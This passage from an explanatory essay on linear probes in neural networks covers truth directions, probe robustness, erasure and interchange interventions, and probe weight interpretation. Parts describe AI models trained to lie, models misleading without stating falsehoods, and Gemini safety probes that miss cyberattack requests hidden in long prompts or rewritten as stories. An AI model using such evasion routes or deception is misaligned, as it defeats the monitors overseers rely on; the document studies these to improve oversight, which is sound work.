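Later work has clarified the dispute about negation. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), Bao, Zhang and colleagues suggested that generalisation depends more on the model than on the probe, though they counted any AUC above 0.5 as a success. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), Poulis, Crovella and Terzi found that it also depends on the layer. They trained probes on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" in the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on negated statements. In layers 4 to 10, the probes had an AUC of about 0 on negated statements,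 though they were nearly perfect on new statements without negation. In the middle layers, they classified both kinds correctly.

An AUC of 0 means that the probe ranks the statements in exactly the wrong order. A readout of whether the city and country belong together would do this on negated statements, because a correct pairing makes an affirmative statement true and a negated one false. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the variation related to truth lay along a direction that flips with negation and how much lay along one that doesn't. At layer 7, the shares were about 0.38 and 0.10. They were equal by layer 12, and after that the direction that doesn't flip had the larger share. Researchers who looked only at layer 7 could therefore reach the opposite conclusion about the same model from those who looked only at layer 20.

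Even in later layers, the direction covers less than its name implies. At layer 25, Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on statements that exactly two of two listed cities are in a given country. On lists of five cities, its AUC was only 0.57. A probe trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82, so their truth was linearly decodable, but along a different direction. Asking the model whether a statement is correct, instead of just presenting it, also made the directions for simple facts nearly orthogonal to the original ones.

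### Domains, conversations and lies

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026), probes on Llama-3.3-70B transferred well among five types of truth but failed on sycophantic lies, in which the model tells users what they want to hear. A probe trained on all the domains did well on all of them, so at least one direction separates true from false in every domain tested. This is the best evidence so far for a general truth direction. It rules out any correlate that fails in even one of those domains, but it doesn't show that the direction will work in untested domains.

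Conversation is a demanding test because the context changes while the facts stay the same. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B yes/no questions, each with an answer, and fitted a "factuality" readout to the model's activations at the answer. They then told the model that it was opposite day, and after a couple of examples the readout scored false answers above true ones. Perhaps it had been tracking the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. To rule this out, they refitted the readout on data that included opposite-day prompts, with answers labelled by whether they were factually true.

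In one scripted conversation, the model's lines praised the spiritual power of chakras and finally claimed that it was a god. The new readout kept working on general science questions throughout, but it reversed on questions about chakras. The model's own answers changed in the same way, with accuracy falling from 78% to 0% on chakra questions but only from 99% to 95% on general ones. In another script, the model argued both sides of a debate about whether it was conscious, and the readings changed back and forth with the side it was arguing. A script that was clearly a science-fiction story had much less effect.

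Lampinen and colleagues favour the explanation that the representations adapt to a role, so that the readout tracks what is correct for the current character to say. Someone looking for what the model treats as true at that moment might count the reversal as a success, but it is a failure if the readout is supposed to track the facts. The disagreement about "truth directions" is partly about which of these concepts the name refers to.

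A lie is a statement that the speaker takes to be false, so a lie detector has to track what the model believes. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four detectors, two of them activation probes. When prompts told 31 open models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. Cooney also tested 13 models that had learned to lie through training and whose hidden beliefs were visible in their written reasoning. The activation probes did much worse on these models, and only a judge that read the reasoning still did well, partly because of how Cooney had verified the beliefs.

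Even a perfect truth probe would miss some deception. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) showed that some models can reliably mislead without saying anything false, so there would be no falsehood for the probe to detect.

### What each remedy rules out

Counterfactual pairs differ in the concept and as little else as possible. They rule out correlates that both members share, such as topic and length, but not the words that differ between them. "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor" differ in gender but also in one pronoun, so a classifier that only counts words could tell them apart.

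Such pairs also make detection look easier than it is. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, describe a probe that reaches an AUC of 1.0 on pairs like these and 0.70 on realistic text, where about 70% of sentences mention no demographic group. Their formula shows why the lower figure isn't evidence of a weak representation. Suppose that a share α of sentences carries a marker, that the probe separates marked sentences perfectly and that unmarked ones score in between. The probe then ranks two sentences from opposite classes correctly unless neither has a marker, in which case it has to guess. This gives

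AUC = 1 − (1 − α)²/2,

which is 0.755 when α is 0.3. With sparser markers and only a hundred sentences, the same probe scores 0.55, which is indistinguishable from chance. An auditor who reported that the model was unbiased would be mistaking a small sample for a clean result.

Text-only baselines test whether a classifier can match a probe's accuracy without the activations. If a classifier that only counts words does as well as the probe, the probe's accuracy is no evidence that it tracks anything beyond wording. If the probe does better, as it did on XSTest, word counts don't fully explain its accuracy, but a subtler correlate such as apparent harm may. The baseline should also be too simple to work out the concept itself. A large language model given only the text could judge many statements correctly, so a probe that only matched it might still be tracking truth.

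A layer-0 baseline fits the same kind of probe to the vectors that enter the first layer, before the network has combined any words. It tests whether the token at the probed position is enough to predict the label. In the study of reasoning types, where accuracy was near chance in the early layers, this baseline would not have revealed a problem, because every prompt ended with the same words and the last position therefore always held the same token. A baseline that averaged the input vectors over the whole prompt would probably have revealed the differences between the benchmarks.

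Testing under held-out conditions is the most powerful of these remedies because it can rule out correlates that nobody thought of, as long as the correlate's relation to the label changes in the new condition. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 2,000 probes, trained to predict whether a model's output was correct, on data that differed increasingly from their training data. On short answers from Llama-3.1-8B, one of the best probes scored 0.63 on familiar data, where 1 is ideal and 0 is chance. It scored 0.46 when one dataset was left out of a varied training mix, and between 0.26 and 0.35 under larger shifts. The model's probability for its own answer, which requires no probe, scored 0.57 throughout.

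Linear probes trained and tested within each dataset still did well, so the information was present in each, but its relation to the activations changed between datasets. A failed transfer is therefore evidence against the claim that one particular readout represents the concept everywhere, though the concept may still be available in each dataset separately.

### When a monitor needs only reliability

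A company that screens requests might reply, like the operator of the robot alarm, that it doesn't need to know what its probe represents as long as the probe catches attacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that led to probes in public versions of Gemini. The probes are used to check for requests to help with cyberattacks, and they require far less computation than having another language model read every prompt.

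The simplest probe design from Kramár and colleagues computes w·h for every token and averages the results. Suppose 20 tokens of an attack score 9 each and all the others score −1. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is 1 and the probe raises an alarm. In a prompt of 100,000 tokens, the same attack gives an average of −0.998. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts and then hid attacks in very long ones full of computer code.

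| Classifier | Long attacks missed (%) | Harmless long prompts flagged (%) | Attacks rewritten as stories missed (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear, average over tokens | 99.13 | 0.5 | 47.56 |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.73 | 13.55 | 14.15 |
| Attention probe | 87.88 | 0.0 | 43.39 |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.34 | 1.17 | 35.50 |
| Selected probe | 3.03 | 1.23 | 42.46 |
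| Gemini 2.5 Flash with instructions | 6.06 | 0.7 | 20.65 |

Taking the highest moving average fixed the dilution but caused false alarms, including on 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. Training an attention probe on long prompts worked well but made training 22 times as expensive. The probe selected for further experiments was trained only on short prompts. It passes each activation vector through a small neural network, computes weighted averages over ten-token windows and keeps the highest, so it is no longer a linear readout. Sending Gemini 2.5 Flash the 8% of prompts with the least certain probe scores gave fewer errors than using either the probe or Gemini alone, though the margins of error were wide.

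Kramár and colleagues could improve these probes without settling what "cyberattack" corresponds to in the activations, which supports the company's reply. Experts can read a prompt and decide whether it asks for an attack, so the company can label examples from each condition it expects, measure the errors and decide whether they are acceptable. But the reply holds only if those conditions cover what the probe will encounter. The linear probe missed only 14% of attacks before anyone tried long prompts, and no one could have predicted from that figure that it would miss 99% of attacks in long prompts. People who want to evade a monitor will look for conditions its operators left out, and they would probably find some, since the selected probe missed 42% of rewritten attacks.

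A lie detector's error rate is harder to measure, because the operator has to know what the model believes in each test case. A dependable way to find that out would make the detector largely unnecessary.

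## Does the model use what the readout reads?

A readout can track exactly the right concept even if the rest of the network does not use what it reads. Suppose the layers after h depend on h only through the score 2h₁ − h₂. Moving h along (1, 2) does not change that score. The network could therefore store the tense of a sentence along (1, 2), where a probe would read it perfectly, without any effect on the output.

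Networks do encode properties that their task doesn't need, as Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained small networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For one version of the training data, they kept only the roughly 70,000 pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help a network choose an answer. They then probed the networks on sentences in both tenses. In one design, the probe identified the tense 82.8% of the time, against 82.9% when the network had trained on the same number of pairs with mixed tenses. (The probe had a hidden layer, so it wasn't linear.)

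Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had been pretrained on other text. With random initial vectors, accuracy fell to about 63%, still above chance, and again it hardly mattered whether tense had varied in training. In an artificial task, networks had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted an irrelevant letter "c" into half the strings at random. Probes detected the "c" well above chance, though less well in smaller networks.

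These experiments show that a property can be easy to decode even when the training task didn't require it, but not that the network doesn't use the property. A network trained only on past-tense sentences might still answer differently when given a present-tense sentence. Testing whether a network uses a property requires intervening on its activations.

### Deleting one direction

The simplest intervention deletes the direction that a probe found. If w is the probe's weight vector, rescaled to length one, the researcher replaces h during the run with

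h′ = h − (h·w)w.

For h = (3, 1) and probe weights (2, −1), removing the component of h along the weights subtracts (2, −1) and leaves h′ = (1, 2), so the probe's score falls from 5 to 0. The later layers then compute from h′. Researchers commonly take a large fall in the model's accuracy as evidence that the model uses what the probe read, and no fall as evidence that it doesn't.

Jiang argues in *Refit the Probe* that neither conclusion follows, because the deletion usually leaves the information in place. Suppose a network stores a yes/no value y twice, so that h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that direction leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read y from the second number. The model's accuracy collapses if the later layers read the first copy, even though y is still available, and stays the same if they read the second, even though the model depends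 entirely on y.

The remedy is to fit a new probe to the activations after the deletion. Jiang did this for transformers, recurrent networks and Mamba networks, which update a running state instead of using attention. The tasks were to track bracket nesting depth, whether the number of 1s so far is odd (parity), and the result of a series of permutations. In a transformer on the bracket task, probe accuracy was 1.000 both before the deletion and after refitting. In a Mamba network on parity, it went from 0.987 to 0.988. In 58 of 60 trained networks, the refitted probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's. On the bracket task, the same deletion reduced the networks' accuracy by nearly a third. Without the refit, a researcher would have taken this drop as proof that the model relied on the deleted information.

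A null result can also come from how someone fitted the probe, if its direction is one along which the activations barely vary.

*Much Easier Said Than Done* reports that in four image networks, removing the individual units that linear probes rank as most important caused only small losses, and only in some cases. By Jiang's argument, this is weak evidence that the networks did not use the probed information, because the remaining units may have carried it too.

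Single deletions still measure how fragile a layer is, but the most fragile layer need not be the one where a probe is most accurate. Jiang trained two pretrained language models further on the bracket task. In Pythia-160M, the probe was most accurate at the last layer (98.8%), but deletion did the most damage four layers earlier, where it lowered performance by 30 points. In Mamba-130M, the probe reached 99.0% at the last layer, where deletion lowered performance by less than one point, compared with 46 points four layers earlier.

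### Deleting every direction a probe can find

If one deletion isn't enough, a researcher can repeat it. In iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Null It Out*, each round trains a linear probe, deletes its direction, and trains a new probe on what is left. The process stops when no linear probe does better than always guessing the commonest label. Each new direction is at right angles to the earlier ones, so after n rounds the result is

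h′ = h − (h·w₁)w₁ − … − (h·wₙ)wₙ.

The deleted directions and all their combinations form a subspace. ("Nullspace" refers to the vectors that a probe's weights turn into zero, which is where each round puts the activations.)

Ravfogel and colleagues tested the method on word vectors from which a linear classifier could distinguish male-associated words from female-associated words without error. After 35 rounds of erasure, the linear classifier's accuracy fell to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still reached 85.0%. Erasure therefore prevents only linear readouts from detecting a concept, and a network's later layers may still use it because they are not linear.

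The method can also remove too much. In the first section's example, a network encodes cat along (1, 0) and happy along (1, 1). Suppose each feature is either present or absent, with all four combinations equally common.

| Text | Activation vector | After deleting (1, −1) | After deleting (1, 0) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Cat | (1, 0) | (½, ½) | (0, 0) |
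| Happy | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Cat and happy | (2, 1) | (1½, 1½) | (0, 1) |

The weights (1, −1) read cat perfectly, so the first round deletes that direction. A refitted probe can still get three of the four cases right, with a threshold between 0 and ½. The second round deletes (1, 1), and nothing remains of either concept. Deleting (1, 0) instead, the difference between the average vectors with and without a cat, removes cat in one step and leaves happy intact. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports the same advantage for gender in word vectors. One deletion along the difference in averages protected against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of deleting probe directions, and it disturbed the rest of the space less.

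### What the deletion costs the model

Amnesic probing erases information from a model and measures the model's behaviour afterwards. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) erased six grammatical properties from the last layer of BERT and recorded how often the model still predicted the right word. Its accuracy before erasure was about 94%. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions, because deleting enough directions of any kind damages the model.

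| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions deleted, of 768 | Word accuracy after erasure (%) | After random deletion (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
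| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes predicted where phrases start and end far more accurately than the 59% expected from guessing, but erasing this information did not reduce BERT's performance. Erasing information about the 12 parts of speech reduced performance by 28 points more than random deletion did. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much erasing the property reduced performance.

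Elazar and colleagues also conclude that grammatical relations matter for predicting words, but this is the weakest of their positive results. The erasure left only 30 of 768 directions, and random deletion on that scale was enough to destroy the model's performance. Another control also weakens the result. When they attached the correct label to each erased vector and retrained the output step, word accuracy returned to 97.3% for the 12 parts of speech, so the missing label could account for the damage. For grammatical relations it reached only 73.8%, so the erasure had removed other useful information.

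The null result for phrases applies only to tests in which BERT's input included the word it had to predict, which is why it was right 94% of the time. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's training, accuracy was 57.7%. Erasing information about where phrases end reduced it to 56.2%, against 57.3% for random deletion, so the erasure had a small effect. The erasure was also at the last layer, and Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have stopped using phrase boundaries by then.

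*Refit the Probe* applies the same method to the networks in which deleting a single direction had been uninformative. It reports the relative drop in accuracy, (clean − ablated) / (clean − chance), where "clean" is accuracy without intervention and "ablated" is accuracy after erasure. For example, a fall from 98% to 64% on a task where chance is 50% is a relative drop of 0.71. On parity, erasure produced an average relative drop of 0.71 in Pythia and 0.89 in Mamba, compared with 0.024 and 0.013 for random subspaces of the same size. Deleting one direction had reduced Pythia's accuracy by at most 3.6 percentage points.

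Jiang's smaller networks gave the same reversal. On parity and permutations, deleting one direction cost at most 4.9%, while erasure cost between 78% and 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and design. (An appendix gives single-direction drops of 19% and 32% for two of the designs on parity, so the size of this contrast is uncertain. The refit result doesn't depend on it.)

The figures of 0.71 and 0.89 also need some caution. The erasure could delete up to 256 of 768 directions, but it brought a probe down to chance in only 4 of 16 runs on the two pretrained models. Results varied widely between the four training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia. On the bracket task, deleting 256 random directions reduced Pythia's performance by 0.42, compared with 0.92 for deleting the erased subspace.

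In one small Mamba network, a new probe scored 51.4% on parity after 23 directions were erased at the last layer, but the network still solved the task. This is puzzling because little more than a rescaling and a linear output step normally follows the last layer, so if the output step can read the answer correctly, a probe should be able to as well. The result may reflect how the probe was fitted more than how the network works.

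### Swapping values between inputs

Deleting a direction can show that the model gets worse without it, but reveals little about what the direction did. An interchange intervention tests a more specific prediction. The researcher runs the model on input A, records the activations, and substitutes some of them into a run on input B. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". If activations from that run make the model complete "The Colosseum is in" with "Paris" as well, they matter for recalling where a landmark is.

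To swap the value along a single direction w of length one, the researcher replaces h_B with

h_B′ = h_B + (w·h_A − w·h_B)w.

Everything perpendicular to w stays as it was in run B. The test is whether B's output changes to what it would have been with A's value of the concept.

A probe's direction is one candidate for w, but a researcher can also search for a direction that makes the swap work. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) did this in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, using a method called Distributed Alignment Search, which starts from a hypothesis about the algorithm the network follows. In their main task, a network received four objects and had to output yes if the left and right pairs both matched or neither did, and no otherwise. The hypothesis was that the network computes whether each pair matches, then compares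 the two results. For (A, B, C, C) the answer is no, because only the right pair matches. If the left pair's result is replaced with the result from an input whose left pair matches, the algorithm's answer changes to yes, and the network's should too.

The search freezes the network and trains a rotation of its activation space. In each training step, it rotates the activation vectors from both runs, swaps the first few coordinates, rotates back, finishes the run and compares the output with the algorithm's answer. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation to reduce the mismatch. Researchers have to choose the number of swapped coordinates in advance, though a later variant, which *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) calls Boundless DAS, learns it. Interchange accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm agree. A perfect score for every variable indicates that all possible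 interventions have the same effect in both, according to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), but in practice researchers test a sample of the interventions.

A two-unit network shows why the rotation matters. It computes whether two inputs are both 1, but its hidden units hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees. It answers yes if the units add up to more than 1.8. For (0, 1) the units are −0.34 and 0.94, and for (1, 1) they are 0.60 and 1.28. Copying the first unit's value from the (1, 1) run into the (0, 1) run gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network still answers no. The algorithm would answer yes, since both inputs should now be 1. If the rotation is undone before the swap, the swap gives 1 and 1 in the original coordinates, the same as for (1, 1), and the network answers yes.

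On the matching task, the search found subspaces with an interchange accuracy of 100%, compared with 73% for the best swap of whole units. These figures are the best of three runs, measured on the training data.

The search fits its directions to the effect of the swap, which can introduce a new kind of error. Geiger and colleagues also ran the search on untrained networks that did no better than chance on the matching task. It failed in small networks, but interchange accuracy rose in networks whose hidden layers were orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input. With enough random units, the search can assemble a subspace that steers the output even though the network has learned nothing.

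### A pathway that is normally dormant

Makelov and colleagues found a related problem in trained networks. In their smallest example, the network turns an input x into h = (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Only h₃ passes x to the output, because h₁ varies with the input but isn't used in the output, and h₂ is used but is always 0.

Swapping along (1, 1, 0)/√2 from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 changes the activation vector from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The swap works perfectly, as it would along the third coordinate, even though it leaves that coordinate unchanged. It uses the variation in the disconnected number to push the dormant one away from 0, which creates a dependence that ordinary runs don't have.

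Large networks can have many such combinations. In the smallest version of GPT-2, the hidden layer of a feed-forward step has 3,072 units and the step's output has 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 independent directions in the hidden layer can't affect the output.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in how GPT-2 completes sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names, such as "After Mary and John reached the shop, John handed a drink to", where the model prefers "Mary". Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on a signal about whether the repeated name came first or second, that later heads use this signal to pick the other name, and that the feed-forward step of layer 8 contributes very little. Makelov and colleagues trained one direction in that feed-forward step, and another in the residual stream just after it, to make swaps reverse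 the order of the names. They measured what percentage of the model's preference for the right name disappeared. A value above 100% means that the preference reversed on average.

| What they swapped | Preference lost (%) | Answers flipped (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feed-forward, trained direction | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| Feed-forward, without the disconnected part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Feed-forward, all units | −8 | 0.0 |
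| Residual stream, trained direction | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| Residual stream, without the disconnected part | 127.5 | 63.1 |
| Residual stream, whole vector | 123.6 | 54.8 |

Swapping along the feed-forward direction removed almost half of the preference. But most of this effect vanished without the direction's disconnected part, which can't influence the output. Swapping all the units at once, which includes everything the direction could carry, slightly strengthened the right answer. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks. Its disconnected part is the part that three of the heads known to pick the name can't read. The whole direction also had a cosine of 0.78 with the direction those heads are most sensitive to, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

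Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the feed-forward weights with random ones. This seems to me the most damaging result for careless use of the search, because random weights can't have learned anything about names.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". On their account, such pathways are simply facts about how networks spread information over many units. (Geiger is also an author of the version of Makelov and colleagues' paper that appeared in 2024.)

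One of their objections is that the test also classifies good directions as illusory. In the small example, everyone agrees that the third coordinate, (0, 0, 1), carries the signal. Without its disconnected part it becomes (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a swap along that vector gives 1.8 instead of 5, so four fifths of a genuine effect looks illusory. But that figure depends on leaving the vector at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues define swaps along vectors of length one, and with that rescaling the output is 5 again. The rescaled test also gives 5 for the supposedly illusory direction, so with a single output it doesn't distinguish the two. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in this example, since rotating the coordinates would exchange the roles of the two directions, but they reply that in a real transformer such a rotation would have to mix units from different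 components.

Wu and colleagues make a stronger case about the measurements. The feed-forward direction flipped only 4.2% of answers, which they read as a failure to find any structure, and their own experiments gave nearly the same figure (4%, against 70% in the residual stream). A model can lose a large fraction of its preference while its behaviour hardly changes. If it gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and a swap reduces this to 0.5025, half of the preference has gone but the answer is the same. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They argued that when several components contribute to one signal, a component that shifts half of it matters, because three such components together would change the answer.

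They got similar results when they tried to swap facts, such as the city of the Eiffel Tower, in a larger GPT-2 model, but they trained each of those directions on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only make the model output one particular answer, and wouldn't transfer to other facts. This objection seems right, but it doesn't affect the experiment on names, which used new names, objects and sentence templates for testing.

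The two groups agree on most of the data but disagree about what a successful swap is evidence for. Even the feed-forward direction weakly supports the claim that changing activations along w can change the answer, but a successful swap isn't enough to show that the model's ordinary answers depend on what passes along w. Swapping the whole component and removing the disconnected part are additional tests that take little extra work, and the feed-forward direction failed both. Like deletion, a swap can also produce combinations of activations that no real input would. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) treats this as a problem for interventions in general.

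### Which concept does the subspace carry?

A swap that passes every check supports only the claim that the output depends on a particular subspace for the kinds of input tested. The residual-stream direction in GPT-2 passed on sentences in which one of two names is repeated. Establishing whether the model uses that direction on other kinds of input would require other experiments.

The subspace may also carry something other than the hypothesised concept. Geiger and colleagues gave a BERT model pairs of sentences that differed in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". Their hypothesised algorithm had one variable for whether the first word implies the second (every taxi is a car) and another for whether the sentence contains a negation, which reverses the answer. The search found a subspace for the implication variable with an interchange accuracy of 100%, but this does not establish that BERT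 represents the relation between the two words.

Then they trained a second rotation inside that subspace to try to swap the identity of a single word. These swaps worked 97 to 98% of the time, so the subspace stored the two words separately, and the network presumably computed the relation between them later. The original test couldn't distinguish a stored relation from a stored pair of words, because swapping both words at once also changes the relation. On the matching task, the same attempt to split "left pair equal" into the individual objects stayed at chance (51%), which is much better evidence that the network had computed the relation itself.

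A passed test also doesn't show how the network computed the information in the subspace, though further swaps can narrow this down. Wu and colleagues tested the signal about name order at successive points in GPT-2. Swaps flipped the answer as predicted 11% of the time just before layer 8, 48% of the time on the output of that layer's attention step alone, and 69% of the time after the whole layer. Swaps in any single attention head of the layer had no effect, so the signal seems to arise from several heads together. These results show where most of the signal enters the residual stream, but not how those heads derive it from the words of the sentence.

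## Can the weights of a readout be interpreted?

A linear probe's weights can mislead us about where in the activations a concept is stored, even when the probe reads only two activations and never makes an error. Linear models have a reputation for being easy to interpret because anyone can look at their coefficients, but this reputation rests on the assumption that a large weight marks an input that matters.

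Suppose the first activation is x₁ = s + n and the second is x₂ = n, where s is the signal we want to read and n is noise. Both s and n have mean 0 and variance 1, and they are independent. Subtracting gives x₁ − x₂ = s, so the weights (1, −1) recover the signal perfectly. The weights are equally large, but x₂ contains no information about s. It gets a weight only because it cancels the noise in x₁.

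In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2013), Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues used this example to warn brain researchers against the common practice of taking large weights as a sign that a brain region was involved in a task. A surgeon who trusted a map of these weights could cut in the wrong place. The network in the first section that stored cat along (1, 0) and happy along (1, 1) has the same form as their example, with cat as the signal and happy as the noise.

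Statisticians call variables like x₂ suppressors. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives a medical example in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure depends on age, a model can predict the disease better by adjusting for age. Age then gets a substantial weight, although age alone would not help predict the disease.

### Filters and patterns

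Haufe and colleagues call the weights that extract a signal a filter. A pattern describes how strongly the signal appears in each activation. In the example, the filter is (1, −1) and the pattern is (1, 0). If Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the pattern a that belongs to a filter w is

a = Σw / Var(w·h).

Each entry of a is the covariance between one activation and the score, divided by the variance of the score. In the example, x₁ has variance 2, x₂ has variance 1 and their covariance is 1, so

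Σw = (2 × 1 + 1 × (−1), 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1)) = (1, 0).

The score has variance 1, so this is already the pattern. A filter and its pattern are guaranteed to point in the same direction only if the activations are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

An activation without signal can even get the largest weight. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, two classes have average activations of (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so only the first activation separates them. But the noise in the two activations is negatively correlated, and the best linear classifier has weights proportional to (1, 2). Adding twice the second activation to the first leaves the gap between the classes at 3 and cuts the noise variance from 1.02 to 0.42. The score's correlation with the label rises from 0.83 with the first activation alone to 0.92 with both.

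They also simulated 64 measurement channels containing a weak signal, a strong distractor and random noise. Across 100 datasets, the weights of a logistic classifier correlated only 0.44 with the true pattern. Converting the weights into patterns raised the correlation to between 0.96 and 0.99. All the filters gave large weights to a corner of the grid that contained the distractor but no signal. These weights were so stable across datasets that they would have passed a significance test, so a weight's stability does not show that its channel contains signal.

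For a least-squares readout, the pattern is proportional to the covariance between each activation and the label. If the label is yes or no, this covariance is proportional to the difference between the average activation vectors of the two classes. Someone who wants only the pattern therefore doesn't need to fit a probe.

The gap between filters and patterns is large in language models. Mehrafarin and Konstas compared them for 150 probes, covering 25 tasks and three layers in each of two models. The median cosine between a probe's weights and its pattern was 0.30 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The median cosine between the pattern and the difference in averages was 0.99, close to what the least-squares formula would give.

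Very different weights can also give nearly the same accuracy. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) classified three kinds of failure in a model's medical answers. Probe weights were 51.2% accurate and vectors computed from contrasts between the groups were 51.5% accurate, but the two sets of directions had cosines of only 0.23 to 0.54. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025), ten probes for toxic text, each trained on 500 examples from the same data, had an average cosine of 0.25 with one another, so their weights can't all mark a single place where the model stores toxicity.

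In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) tested whether filters and patterns match a known direction of change. They added artificial features to images, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions, and compared the activations with and without the feature. In all 13 convolutional layers of an image network, the filter separated the two classes better, while the pattern was closer to the true direction of change. The comparison favours patterns somewhat, because a pattern is a difference between averages, which is nearly the same as an average of such changes. Still, it confirms that the most accurate readout needn't point in the direction the activations move when the feature appears.

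In a sparse autoencoder, the encoder's weights act as filters and the decoder's directions act as patterns. Garg and colleagues note that researchers have been confused about which set holds the "true" feature vectors. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) recommends using the encoder to detect a concept and the decoder to specify which direction a model should not rely on.

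### The choice of coordinates

Weights also depend on the coordinates in which someone writes the activations. Let A be any invertible matrix. If we replace every activation vector h by Ah and the weights w by A⁻ᵀw, where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse transpose of A, every score stays the same:

(A⁻ᵀw)·(Ah) = w·h.

In the example, suppose we use x₁ − x₂ and x₂ as the new coordinates. The activation vector becomes (s, n) and the weights change from (1, −1) to (1, 0), but the readout gives every input the same score as before. For any nonzero list of weights, one choice of A turns the list into (1, 0, …, 0), and another makes all the weights equal. The size of a weight is therefore meaningful only if the coordinate it multiplies is meaningful.

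Multiplying the activations by a matrix A also changes a pattern, like a steering vector, from a to Aa, so the pattern still describes the same movement through activation space.

We have little reason to treat the residual stream's coordinates as special, since rotating them and adjusting the weights to match shouldn't change the network's output. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tested this in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, using a model with 200 million parameters and a slightly simplified normalisation step. Random rotations changed the model's loss of about 3.02 by less than training from a different random starting point would.

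But in a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates reached extreme values, which wouldn't happen if training had chosen the coordinates at random. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah tentatively attributed this to Adam, a training algorithm that rescales its updates separately for each stored number. A follow-up post on LessWrong, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, reports that the effect disappears when Adam is replaced with SGD, a simpler algorithm. So a coordinate can look important because of the training algorithm, even if it doesn't stand for any concept.

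Two models can give identical output scores for every input even if their final-layer coordinates differ by more than a rotation. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, proved that an invertible linear map, possibly with a constant shift, turns one such model's final activation vectors into the other's, provided that the activations and the output weights use every dimension. Testing the models' outputs therefore cannot show which coordinates are right.

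A researcher might reply that the coordinates are facts about the particular network that training produced. Yao and colleagues accept this but point out that a claim about those coordinates then covers only that network. Extending the claim to other networks requires evidence that the same structure appears in other training runs.

Individual coordinates are more likely to be meaningful inside a feed-forward step, because the network applies a nonlinear function to each hidden unit separately and rotating the coordinates would change what it computes. But the hidden units are usually correlated, so a readout's weights on them still mix the signal with corrections for noise.

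### Directions that hardly vary

We can easily remove correlations between activations by projecting them onto their principal components, which are directions at right angles to each other. We can then analyse the weight on each component separately. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) uses principal components to show how a least-squares probe can go badly wrong.

Let zⱼ be the activation of example j along one component and fⱼ the value the probe should predict, both with their averages subtracted. Ridge regression chooses the weight w on this component that minimises

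Σ(wzⱼ − fⱼ)² + λw²,

where the last term penalises large weights and λ sets its strength. Setting the derivative to zero gives w(Σzⱼ² + λ) = Σzⱼfⱼ. Dividing by the number of examples, n, gives

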